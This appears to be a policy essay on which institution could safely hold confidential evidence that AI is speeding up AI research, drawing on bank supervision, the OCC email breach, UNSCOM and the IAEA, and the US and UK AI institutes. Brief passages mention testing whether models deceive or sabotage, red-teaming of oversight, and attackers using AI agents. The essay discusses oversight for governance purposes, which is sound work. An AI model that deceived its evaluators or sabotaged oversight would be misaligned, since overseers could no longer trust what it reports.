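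After SVB failed, the Board published many of its confidential records on the bank, saying in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that the events were exceptional. Employees who hadn't supervised SVB wrote the review in under seven weeks and acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight. In a cover letter released with the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers most, but also supervisors who hadn't been forceful enough.

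A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed about the remedy, arguing that examiners already had powerful tools but had been acting more like management consultants, and should concentrate on the core risks that cause banks to fail. Examiners who can see everything can still focus on the wrong risks, and the list of findings gives his argument some support. About 13 of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

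### Looser rules in 2026

Regulators have since started to relax the secrecy rules, mainly to make things easier for banks. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, argued in January 2026 that broad secrecy hinders useful coordination, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. The FDIC proposed new rules in June and the OCC in August. Both would let banks share supervisory information without asking permission first, for example with contractors and potential merger partners who agree to keep it confidential. The OCC would limit a bank to three potential merger partners per deal, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*. The OCC's rule was still a proposal on 19 October, according to Meyerson and Allexon (2026), in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*.

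Depositors would gain little from most of the OCC's plan, but two parts of it could eventually inform the public. Trade associations could receive anonymised findings and publish aggregates of them (Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*), and the strictest secrecy could end after 25 years (ABA Banking Journal (2026)). Twenty-five years is far too long to withhold evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, because most of it would interest only historians by then.

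Supervisors have also become more cautious about holding sensitive data, perhaps because an intruder had been reading the OCC's email. In July 2026 the three agencies agreed that examiners could read highly sensitive documents at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept redacted versions. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* notes that banks cannot enforce this arrangement and that examiners can still insist on keeping a document. The arrangement is close to how nuclear inspectors handle sensitive designs, and a custodian could adopt it from the start.

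In August the OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That fits the complaint about SVB's examiners, but it could lead examiners to pay less attention to poor governance, which was part of why SVB's managers let the risks grow.

### Examiners inside an AI company

Large banks have dedicated teams of examiners who meet managers regularly and read internal reports all year. METR examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks. A year-round team would be much more likely to notice if a company quietly changed a definition or moved its most automated work to a new group.

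Residents can also grow too close to the company. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff worried about examiners deferring to the banks they worked in. Rotating examiners regularly helps. US law also bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave government, from working for a bank they examined. An AI custodian might need a longer ban because AI companies can offer much higher pay, but a long ban would put off the experts the custodian most needs to hire.

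Staffing would be difficult in any case. The San Francisco Fed planned a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank and had 15 by the end of 2022. Placing teams of 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would take 80 people who understand frontier AI research and don't work for a company that does it.

The custodian should also have people at a company well before it crosses any threshold that triggers the strictest AI rules. The Federal Reserve began to form SVB's new supervisory team only after the company had crossed the $100 billion threshold, and the team's first ratings came 18 months later. If the strictest AI rules also began at a threshold, as Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest, a fast-growing company might be far past it before a new team understood how the company worked.

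A common table like the 2009 table of loss rates would also be useful for AI. A custodian could give every company the same default assumptions, such as how much time an AI agent saves on a well-specified experiment, and accept a different figure only with evidence. Supervisors also examine several banks at once with the same scope, which makes an unusual bank easier to spot. Similar examinations of AI companies would show whether a reported speed-up was specific to one company or common to the industry.

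### Without licences or insured deposits

Bank examiners' findings matter because a bank can't operate without a charter, and regulators can close it within a day. Banking law also requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. American AI companies need no licence to train or use a model, so a resident examiner could report an alarming finding, but perhaps not to anyone with the power to stop the work.

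Deposit insurance protects most bank customers when supervisors fail. After SVB closed, the government guaranteed even its uninsured deposits within two days. Nobody could compensate the public in the same way if a custodian overlooked a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Waiting for conclusive evidence, as SVB's supervisors did, could therefore do much more harm in AI than in banking.

AI companies, however, have no depositors who need to withdraw their money before everyone else does. Bad news might lower a company's share price or alarm a foreign government, but it wouldn't usually destroy the company overnight. The risk of runs, which is probably the best reason for keeping bank ratings secret, is therefore a weak reason for secrecy about AI companies, though the argument from candour still applies.

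Bank supervisors can also compare today's figures with a long record. In 2009 they compared their estimate of loan losses, 9.1% over two years, with loss rates going back to 1921 and found it was higher than any in the Great Depression. Banks file quarterly accounts on standard forms, so examiners know which figures are normal. METR's baseline for Anthropic's speed-up, by contrast, covered only 2023 to 2025.

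## How could a custodian's data leak or be stolen?

Secrecy rules like those of the bank supervisors restrain only people willing to obey them. The OCC's rules didn't stop an intruder from reading its email for almost two years. Evidence could also get out without a break-in. An employee could pass it on, a former employee could take it to a rival, or a court or freedom-of-information law could force its release. A government could also use it for a purpose the companies never agreed to.

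### What a thief would gain

AI companies usually worry most about losing model weights. Someone who steals weights can run the model without paying to train it, but gets only that model, which newer ones soon overtake. Stolen evidence of acceleration would help a rival or a foreign government make plans, though it wouldn't let them run a model.

A rival that read a company's computing records could see which lines of research the company had expanded after early results and which it had dropped. A foreign government could learn how close the company was to automating its research and use that to decide whether to race, negotiate or attempt sabotage. Permission lists and incident logs could help someone steal the company's model weights.

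Evidence is also much easier to take than model weights. Under Plan A's cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte of weights. Copying a one-megabyte report of the custodian's conclusions would take a second, and an employee could remember the main finding without copying anything. Defences designed for weights would therefore do little to protect the evidence.

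### The break-in at the OCC

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity in its email. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and shut the hackers out. They had probably had access to about 148,000 emails since roughly May 2023, according to a letter to the US Treasury from SIFMA and three other financial industry groups (SIFMA, 2025).

In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC said there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of banks. A week later, in a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to it. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that some banks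 had learned the extent of the breach from the press. Banks routinely send the OCC assessments of their own cyber weaknesses, and they didn't yet know whether the hackers had those assessments too.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information electronically, according to the reporters' unnamed sources. Accounts differ on whether Bank of America also paused. Banking Dive cited a Wall Street Journal report that it had, while Bursztynsky, in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*, wrote that it was moving to channels it considered safer. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order at the time, kept sharing information as before. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never emailed classified information.

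OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access, so supervision continued. But David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. In June, banks were still reconnecting. An AI company that shares evidence voluntarily could stop altogether after a breach, and few people would blame it.

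The OCC has since strengthened its security. Its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes support from three outside security firms and an effort to match the controls its examiners look for at banks. It also says the agency earned Level 4, the second-highest grade, in its security audit for fiscal year 2025, the year it discovered the breach. A custodian's good audit result should therefore reassure companies only a little.

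### An old server at the IAEA

The IAEA lost data from a machine it had stopped using. In November 2012 hackers published contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the agency and called on them to investigate Israel's nuclear programme. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) quotes a spokesperson saying the data came from an old server the agency had shut down some time earlier. Nobody had wiped the server, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

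AFP's *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked* (2012) reported that Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, was "confident" that the hackers had not stolen safeguards information, though he admitted that the analysis was unfinished. Hours later the hackers claimed to have published confidential material, and the agency declined to comment, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*. The known harm was small, but Amano's uncertainty is a good reason to keep an inventory of what each machine holds and to delete what nobody needs.

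If the custodian deletes old records, it can't release them later for outsiders to check its work. The company could store those records instead, while the custodian keeps only their digital fingerprints.

### Insiders and former staff

In 2023 an employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US financial regulator, sent confidential records to a personal email account. Two years later the bureau's inspector general found that its guidance still didn't properly limit access to confidential supervisory information. According to SIFMA's letter, the bureau also had no guidance on consequences for staff responsible for a breach and no set process for notifying affected companies.

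Insiders may also be working for someone else. Åke Sellström, who had worked for UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, recalled a colleague who made too many copies of documents. Others visited their embassies at night although they weren't really allowed to, he said in an interview reported by the New Zealand Herald. He found this behaviour strange, which isn't evidence of spying, but a custodian that kept no record of copying would have only impressions like his to rely on.

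AI companies fear that assessors will leave for a rival and take what they know with them. Even a former employee who handed in every document on leaving can keep getting information from friends who stayed. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million after a banker it had hired from the New York Fed obtained confidential supervisory information from a former colleague there.

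### Courts and records requests

A custodian's confidential data can also become public without anyone breaking a rule. In 2011 the Federal Reserve released records showing which banks had borrowed from its discount window, a source of emergency loans, during the financial crisis, after Bloomberg sued for records of its lending under the Freedom of Information Act. The Fed had relied on the exemption for confidential commercial information. An appeals court ruled that the exemption didn't apply because it covers only information an agency obtains from someone else, and the Fed had generated the loan records itself.

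A government custodian's own estimate of a company's research speed might fail the same test. The Act doesn't cover a nonprofit like METR, but a court could still order METR to produce records in a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI. Legislators could prevent both kinds of release with a specific exemption and a rule on subpoenas, as they did for bank examinations. They would need to act before the first company handed anything over, because its lawyers will ask about current law.

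### American spying through UNSCOM

In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM. UNSCOM's leaders had known about that operation, which was meant to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In March, Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post on a second operation that they had not known about. According to unnamed officials and documents, American intelligence agencies had for three years used the inspection teams as cover to listen to ordinary Iraqi military communications, which were generally unrelated to UNSCOM's work.

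The evidence for the second operation is good but not conclusive. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, told Gellman, "I think it can't be true," because Iraqi technicians would have noticed. MacAskill later wrote in *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* that the UN, the US government and former inspectors had all confirmed CIA involvement, though he didn't distinguish between the two operations.

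Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms inspections but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. A government might reason the same way about a custodian of acceleration evidence, since the government could gain a great deal from the evidence and the custodian would suffer most of the damage if the operation were discovered.

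Iraq had already shut out the inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998, so the press reports alone didn't end the inspections. But the Arms Control Association thought that the reports in early 1999 might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A panel that reported to the UN Security Council that March recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and that information flow only from intelligence agencies to the inspectors, not back. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, so the recommendations came mostly from insiders.

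UNSCOM's successor, led by Hans Blix, took much of this advice. MacAskill reports that the UN paid all its staff, that it recruited about half of them directly, and that only a quarter had worked for UNSCOM. Blix still told Iraq's foreign minister that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated".

The one-way rule can make evidence harder to interpret. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that inspectors would work less well if they couldn't share information with governments. For example, when inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the country that had supplied it for more information. A custodian of AI evidence might similarly need a government's help to tell whether a strange log entry came from a foreign hacker. The rule could allow such questions, as long as the custodian chose when to ask them and recorded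 what it revealed. But the custodian should have a legal duty to refuse requests from a government that wants the evidence to choose a defence contractor or help a favoured company.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iran accused the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Israel. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, an Iranian intelligence source said captured Israeli documents showed that the agency had given Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence and had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

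The documents that Iranian outlets published over the following days were much weaker than this. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* describes alleged records of contacts between Rafael Grossi, who has headed the agency since 2019, and Israel's envoy to it, including a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, so a meeting between the two is little evidence of a leak. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch, and The Jerusalem Post noted that some of the documents were already public. Both newspapers are Israeli, but anyone can check whether a document was public.

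Grossi has denied that the agency leaked information used to target scientists, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, an article sympathetic to Iran. He has also accused Iran of taking the agency's secrets. A confidential agency report from May 2025 cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed sensitive agency documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

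Iran's account has varied. Its intelligence minister later alleged that Israel had spied on the agency (Channel 8, *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*), which would make the agency at least partly a victim. In March 2026 Iran complained about remarks Grossi had made publicly in Washington about its nuclear sites (Iran International, *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*). In early November Iran's atomic energy chief was still accusing him of giving sensitive information to the country's enemies, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet friendly to Iran.

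Iran is not known to have published anything showing that the agency passed Iranian secrets to Israel, though outsiders can't rule it out. An AI company that disliked a custodian's findings could make a similar accusation, and without reliable records of who had opened each file, the custodian could do little more than deny it.

### One copy or six

Several custodians could check one another, and no single one could bury a warning. But each additional copy gives thieves another target. Suppose a safety institute, a regulator, a statistical office, an intelligence agency, the White House and an independent evaluator all hold the evidence, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

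$$
1 - (1 - 0.05)^6 = 1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26
$$

or about 26%. Over five years it rises to about 79%, compared with 23% for a single holder. To bring the yearly risk for all six back down to 5%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.85%.

How much a breach exposes depends on what each holder has:

| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Chance that everything leaks in a year | Average share exposed in a year |
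|---|---|---|---|
| One holder with all the evidence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Six holders, each with all of it | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Six holders, each with a different sixth | 26% | 1 in 64 million | 5% |

Splitting the evidence makes a total loss extremely unlikely, but it also prevents any holder from comparing a company's computing records with its incident logs. The real chance of a total loss would be higher than the table shows, because the holders might use the same email provider or security contractor, and one flaw could then expose them all. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has a long enough record of such custodians to estimate it.

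A reasonable compromise is to give one custodian full access and share its conclusions with the others. If the others doubt a conclusion, they would have the right to inspect particular records at the company. Cryptographic methods that compute a result from hidden inputs might further reduce the number of full copies.

### Keeping less and watching it better

The company will have its own copy of the evidence whatever the custodian does. If the company and the custodian each face a 5% risk, a second full copy raises the chance of a breach from 5% to almost 10%. Leaving the records on the company's premises avoids most of that increase. SIFMA and its partners asked for this after the OCC breach, and the banking agencies' July 2026 agreement on highly sensitive documents partly meets that request. Banks also have reasons unrelated to hacking for wanting supervisors to hold less of their data,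 but the examiners who kept working inside the banks in 2025 showed that the arrangement can continue after a breach.

Keeping the logs at the company can't protect everything, though. The OCC's intruder read email, and a custodian's staff would still email one another about their findings. A message saying that one company's research had doubled in speed might be worth more to a thief than the logs behind it. A company could also watch which files assessors opened and work out what they suspected. Whistleblowers' reports should never be stored at the company.

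The custodian can collect less detail, for example by noting the main rule in a permission list but not the exceptions. Delay also works for computing budgets, but it is dangerous for measures of research speed. If research is running at twice its former pace, a three-month delay hides progress that used to take six months.

Access logs let a custodian find out who opened a file, if someone outside the team using the files reviews the logs. Vetting can identify assessors with debts, foreign ties or shares in a rival, but it is slow. The custodian should have a deadline for telling companies about a breach. The OCC gives banks 36 hours to report serious computer incidents to it, and SIFMA wants agencies to tell affected companies within 72 hours.

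### Attackers with AI agents

After the Hugging Face attack, a custodian has to expect attackers who can use many capable agents at once. If such attackers doubled each holder's yearly risk of a breach from 5% to 10%, the chance of a breach at one or more of six holders in a year would rise from 26% to 47%.

AI also makes stolen data easier to use. Eight weeks after discovering its breach, the OCC was still reviewing the emails with data scientists and outside experts. A thief with good AI agents could probably sort the same emails in hours, so being buried in a large archive no longer protects a sensitive figure. Agents could also combine stolen fragments with published summaries to recover details the custodian had deliberately left out.

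AI agents can also help defenders. The OCC's intruder went unnoticed for about 21 months, and agents that continuously reviewed access logs might have detected the intrusion much sooner. But the best agents come from the companies the custodian would be examining. If the custodian sends its files to one company's AI service, that company could see evidence about its rivals. A custodian should therefore run its monitoring agents on its own machines, even if that means using a weaker model. It should also make sure that no agent can edit the access logs.

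## Can government AI safety institutes be trusted with the evidence?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) already handle frontier developers' secrets and test their models before public release. CAISSI was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Giving evidence of acceleration to either institute would be quicker than setting up a new custodian, and their staff already know the companies. But both institutes depend on the companies' goodwill, and in 2026 the White House restricted the work of both.

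### Models without research records

CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. It announced three more on 5 May 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements cover tests before and after release as well as joint research. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which show what a model could do for someone who got around its protections.

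NIST's description doesn't mention how much AI research the companies' own systems do. The agreements support "information-sharing", so a company could probably use them to hand over this data, but nothing in the announcement suggests it has to. AISI's arrangements look similar. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes its director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote to a parliamentary committee in September about "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

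With access to the model alone, an institute can collect three of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking automation. It can score the model on AI research tasks, compare it with human researchers, and test whether it deceives or sabotages. A fourth metric, oversight red-teaming, also needs the company's monitoring system. The other ten come from the company's staff, accounts and internal records.

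A model's score on a test of research tasks doesn't show how much real work a company gives it. If a model can complete 90% of the tasks, one company might give it nearly all of its real work, while another might give it half because reviewers don't trust the results.

The institutes would also need to see how the work was done. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests of a flight-booking agent check only whether it booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake along the way. A test of only the finished experiment has the same weakness.

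Congress could require companies to report more. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential risk summaries, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that IFP describes, would require reports on models that companies use only internally. A company would have to report, for example, a model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This comes closer to acceleration evidence than anything in the voluntary agreements, but it still covers what a model can do rather than how much it is speeding up the company's research. The word "unprompted" might also exclude most research agents, which work on tasks that people give them.

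### The American centre stops publishing

In 2025 CAISI looked like a reasonable candidate. Its September evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The same month, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in one of its agents. Neither example involved evidence that an American developer wanted to hide, but the centre was doing competent work and the public could read some of it.

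The centre's position became much less secure in 2026. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal.

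The same report said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was supposed to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI testing. The centre kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing.

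The Journal relied on unnamed people, but later events support its account. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, so there might have been a good reason for a pause. That risk would justify removing details or delaying a particular report, but it is a weaker reason for stopping all reports for five months.

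A custodian in the same position could keep collecting evidence and writing accurate warnings that never left the government. Outsiders might not know whether silence meant that research was progressing normally or that officials had blocked a report.

### Closer to the president

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* says that by November the centre had a budget of only $10 million a year and no permanent director. Fall had resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was also running the centre. Two unnamed former government officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

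Critics told AP that the arrangement might politicise the centre's decisions, or lead it to alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second group has a point, because an independent office that no senior official listens to isn't much use in an emergency. IFP also wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

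But IFP also wants the centre to have autonomy, and an informal reporting line makes autonomy hard to check. If an official asks a scientist in conversation to soften a conclusion, there may be no record of the original wording. A formal arrangement could give the president a warning as soon as the centre had written it, without letting the White House edit it. Sending the same text to the relevant congressional committees at the same time would make it harder to suppress.

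The agreements create another conflict of interest. NIST calls the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and its testing is partly meant to help the government understand international AI competition. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a report that their research is moving dangerously fast. The companies have also supported the centre. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised its testing. OpenAI has worked with the centre, so its support is useful evidence of the centre's expertise, but a company might also prefer a voluntary testing partner to a security agency that could delay its models.

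### Washington decides what London sees

AISI is better funded than CAISSI, whose budget AP puts at about one-eighth of AISI's. This implies that AISI has around $80 million a year. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But most of the companies it tests are American, which proved a serious weakness in September 2026.

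On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained the request by saying that the developers are American and that Washington treats every new frontier model this way.

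AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, but it isn't clear who decided to withhold it. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the White House's request. But Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation, and British officials told the Financial Times that the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

The request was fairly mild. A government might reasonably want to protect its own computer systems before a foreign agency receives a model that can attack them. If the US tested the model first but worked quickly, AISI would face only a delay. But even a delay could matter a great deal for evidence of acceleration, and the US government might be more reluctant to share a company's research records than a model the company was about to sell.

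The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI had no legal right to the access, so restoring it depended on persuading the Americans.

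Parliament could create such a right, but it would be hard to enforce against companies whose records and staff are mostly in the United States. Google DeepMind is an exception because its headquarters are in London, so a British law could probably give AISI good access there. But a custodian with deep access to one company and only occasional access to its rivals would struggle to compare them.

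### Britain's institute and the public record

British ministers created AISI in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A later government could change its purpose, merge it with another body or close it without repealing a law. AISI is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to hand over records or delay a release.

The UK's AISI has a better publication record than CAISI. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its test methods confidential to prevent developers from gaming them, and would publish a selection of results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. A similar report on the automation of AI development could show an industry-wide trend. But AISI chooses what to publish, so a reader can't tell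 which results it left out or whether a company objected to them.

De Zoete's letter is a modest point in AISI's favour. He acknowledged to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee within weeks that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, so Members of Parliament could question ministers about it. A custodian should have to report any loss of access in the same way, because the public needs to know when the reassurances it receives are based on old data.

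### Keeping companies' secrets

The US Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees, including CAISI staff, to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act covers a company's processes and operations, so it would probably protect records of how a company divides its computing power.

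That law doesn't stop information from moving within the government. NIST says that evaluators from other agencies may take part in tests, and a task force of specialists from several agencies gives regular feedback. These specialists bring expertise that a small centre lacks, in fields such as weapons. But a company that gave CAISI its computing records might reasonably ask which of those agencies could read them and why. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which would protect the records from theft but could make it harder to publish anything based on them.

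Freedom-of-information law could also force CAISI to release its own estimates, since they might fall outside the exemption for business secrets, as the Federal Reserve's loan records did. Commerce could partly solve this with a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner company. Five years is probably long enough for acceleration evidence, but the officials deciding whether to withhold it would be the same ones who might want to hide a warning.

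A recent case suggests that officials can also resist disclosure without a special exemption. The White House cyber office declined in November to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit that sued for the documents. The refusal might reassure companies, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the testing.

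AISI is part of a government department, so it has to answer requests under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The act has an absolute exemption for information that someone else supplied in confidence, if disclosing it would let the supplier sue. A company's logs would normally qualify. AISI's own estimate of the company's research speed might not, and AISI would then have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for harm to commercial interests. That exemption requires officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest, and a requester who disagrees with their decision can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. A company would dislike the uncertainty, but the right to appeal gives the public a useful check that doesn't depend on a minister's permission.

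### Paying for a stronger American centre

In March 2025, METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* proposed that the US government measure how far AI companies had automated their research. It suggested encouraging developers to publish automation data in a way that protects privacy. Developers could also report figures such as the ratio of their R&D spending on computing to their spending on labour.

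This ratio is as ambiguous as the capital share. In the earlier example, a company spent 6 units on computing and 3 on labour, a ratio of 2. The ratio would rise to 4 if the company doubled its computing budget for a larger training run, or if it used AI to halve its labour bill. METR offered the ratio as an early warning sign, which seems fair, but somebody would need access to the company's records to find out what caused the change.

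METR wanted the federal statistical agencies, not the US institute, to collect these numbers through frequent national surveys of R&D automation. The institute would help developers test dangerous capabilities and might review their risk plans and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). This division would protect the statistics from the politics of model testing, but the agency staff who saw an odd figure would not be the people best able to explain it.

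IFP would give the centre much more of the work. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and had earlier suggested a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommended $50–100 million, so funding on this scale also has support on the political right. IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside frontier AI companies, where they could learn about major research projects and how the companies use their models internally. Of all the proposals for the centre, placing staff inside companies would do the most to give it evidence of acceleration.

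By IFP's figures, each member of staff would cost about $457,000 a year, including a share of computing and other expenses. The centre's current $10 million budget would pay for about 22 people. Placing teams of 20 at four companies would take 80 people and cost about $37 million, nearly four times that budget. With $84 million, the centre could pay for those teams and another 104 people for model testing and other work. But if hiring people who could work at an AI company cost twice as much, the same money would pay for only 92 people, leaving 12 for work outside the companies.

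A larger budget wouldn't make the centre independent. IFP also wants it to sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise the computing used by their safety researchers, and to write guidelines on when automated research becomes too risky. The centre would then judge companies it was also helping, against thresholds it had written. Staff might hesitate to report that a company had crossed a threshold if doing so would endanger a research partnership they had spent years building. Separating the assessors from the staff who run the contracts would reduce this problem, as would giving the assessors their own budget.

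### Comparing the two institutes

Neither the UK's AISI nor the US's CAISI is ready to be the main custodian of the evidence. AISI is stronger on independence and publication, but CAISI is better placed to get access because most of the companies are American.

| Criterion | CAISSI | AISI | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good for models; no known right to research records | Good for many models, but vulnerable to decisions in Washington | A legal duty on companies to provide specified records |
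| Expertise | Respected testers, but few resources and unstable leadership | Larger budget and wide testing experience | Staff who understand how companies run their research |
| Secrecy | Criminal penalties for leaks, but other agencies take part in tests | Strong protection for submissions, less certain for its own findings | Limits on who may use the evidence, and for what |
| Independence | Weak; officials have already stopped its reports | Moderate; ministers control it and companies can refuse access | A fixed term for the director and a protected budget |
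| Authority to warn | Can advise officials, but currently publishes nothing | Can publish and inform Parliament, but can't compel action | A right to send warnings to legislators without approval |

The American changes would matter more, because a US law could reach most of the important evidence. Congress would need to protect the centre's reports before making companies hand over their records. Otherwise, officials who can already stop the centre from publishing would also control the best evidence of acceleration, and the public might learn less than it does from companies' voluntary disclosures.

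The two institutes could also check each other. In late 2024 they jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. For acceleration evidence, CAISI could hold the records and let a few AISI assessors read them in the United States. If the White House blocked a report, someone outside its control would know the report existed. The American government would have to agree to this in advance, and AISI would be wise to get the agreement in writing, given September's dispute.

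## Should a regulator or a statistical office hold the evidence?

The British and American AI institutes can't order a company to hand over its research records or punish it for falsifying them. A regulator can have both powers, so it would receive a report every quarter even if the company didn't want to cooperate. But the company would write each report knowing that the regulator could fine it or delay its next model. It would have a reason to pick the most favourable definition and settle every doubtful case in its own favour, and this kind of bias is much harder to prove than falsification.

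Unlike a regulator, a statistical office promises companies that nobody will use their answers against them. This removes much of their reason to distort the figures, but the office can do very little if those answers are alarming.

### What European officials can do with a report

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act bind the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" and lists trade secrets and national security among the interests to protect. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

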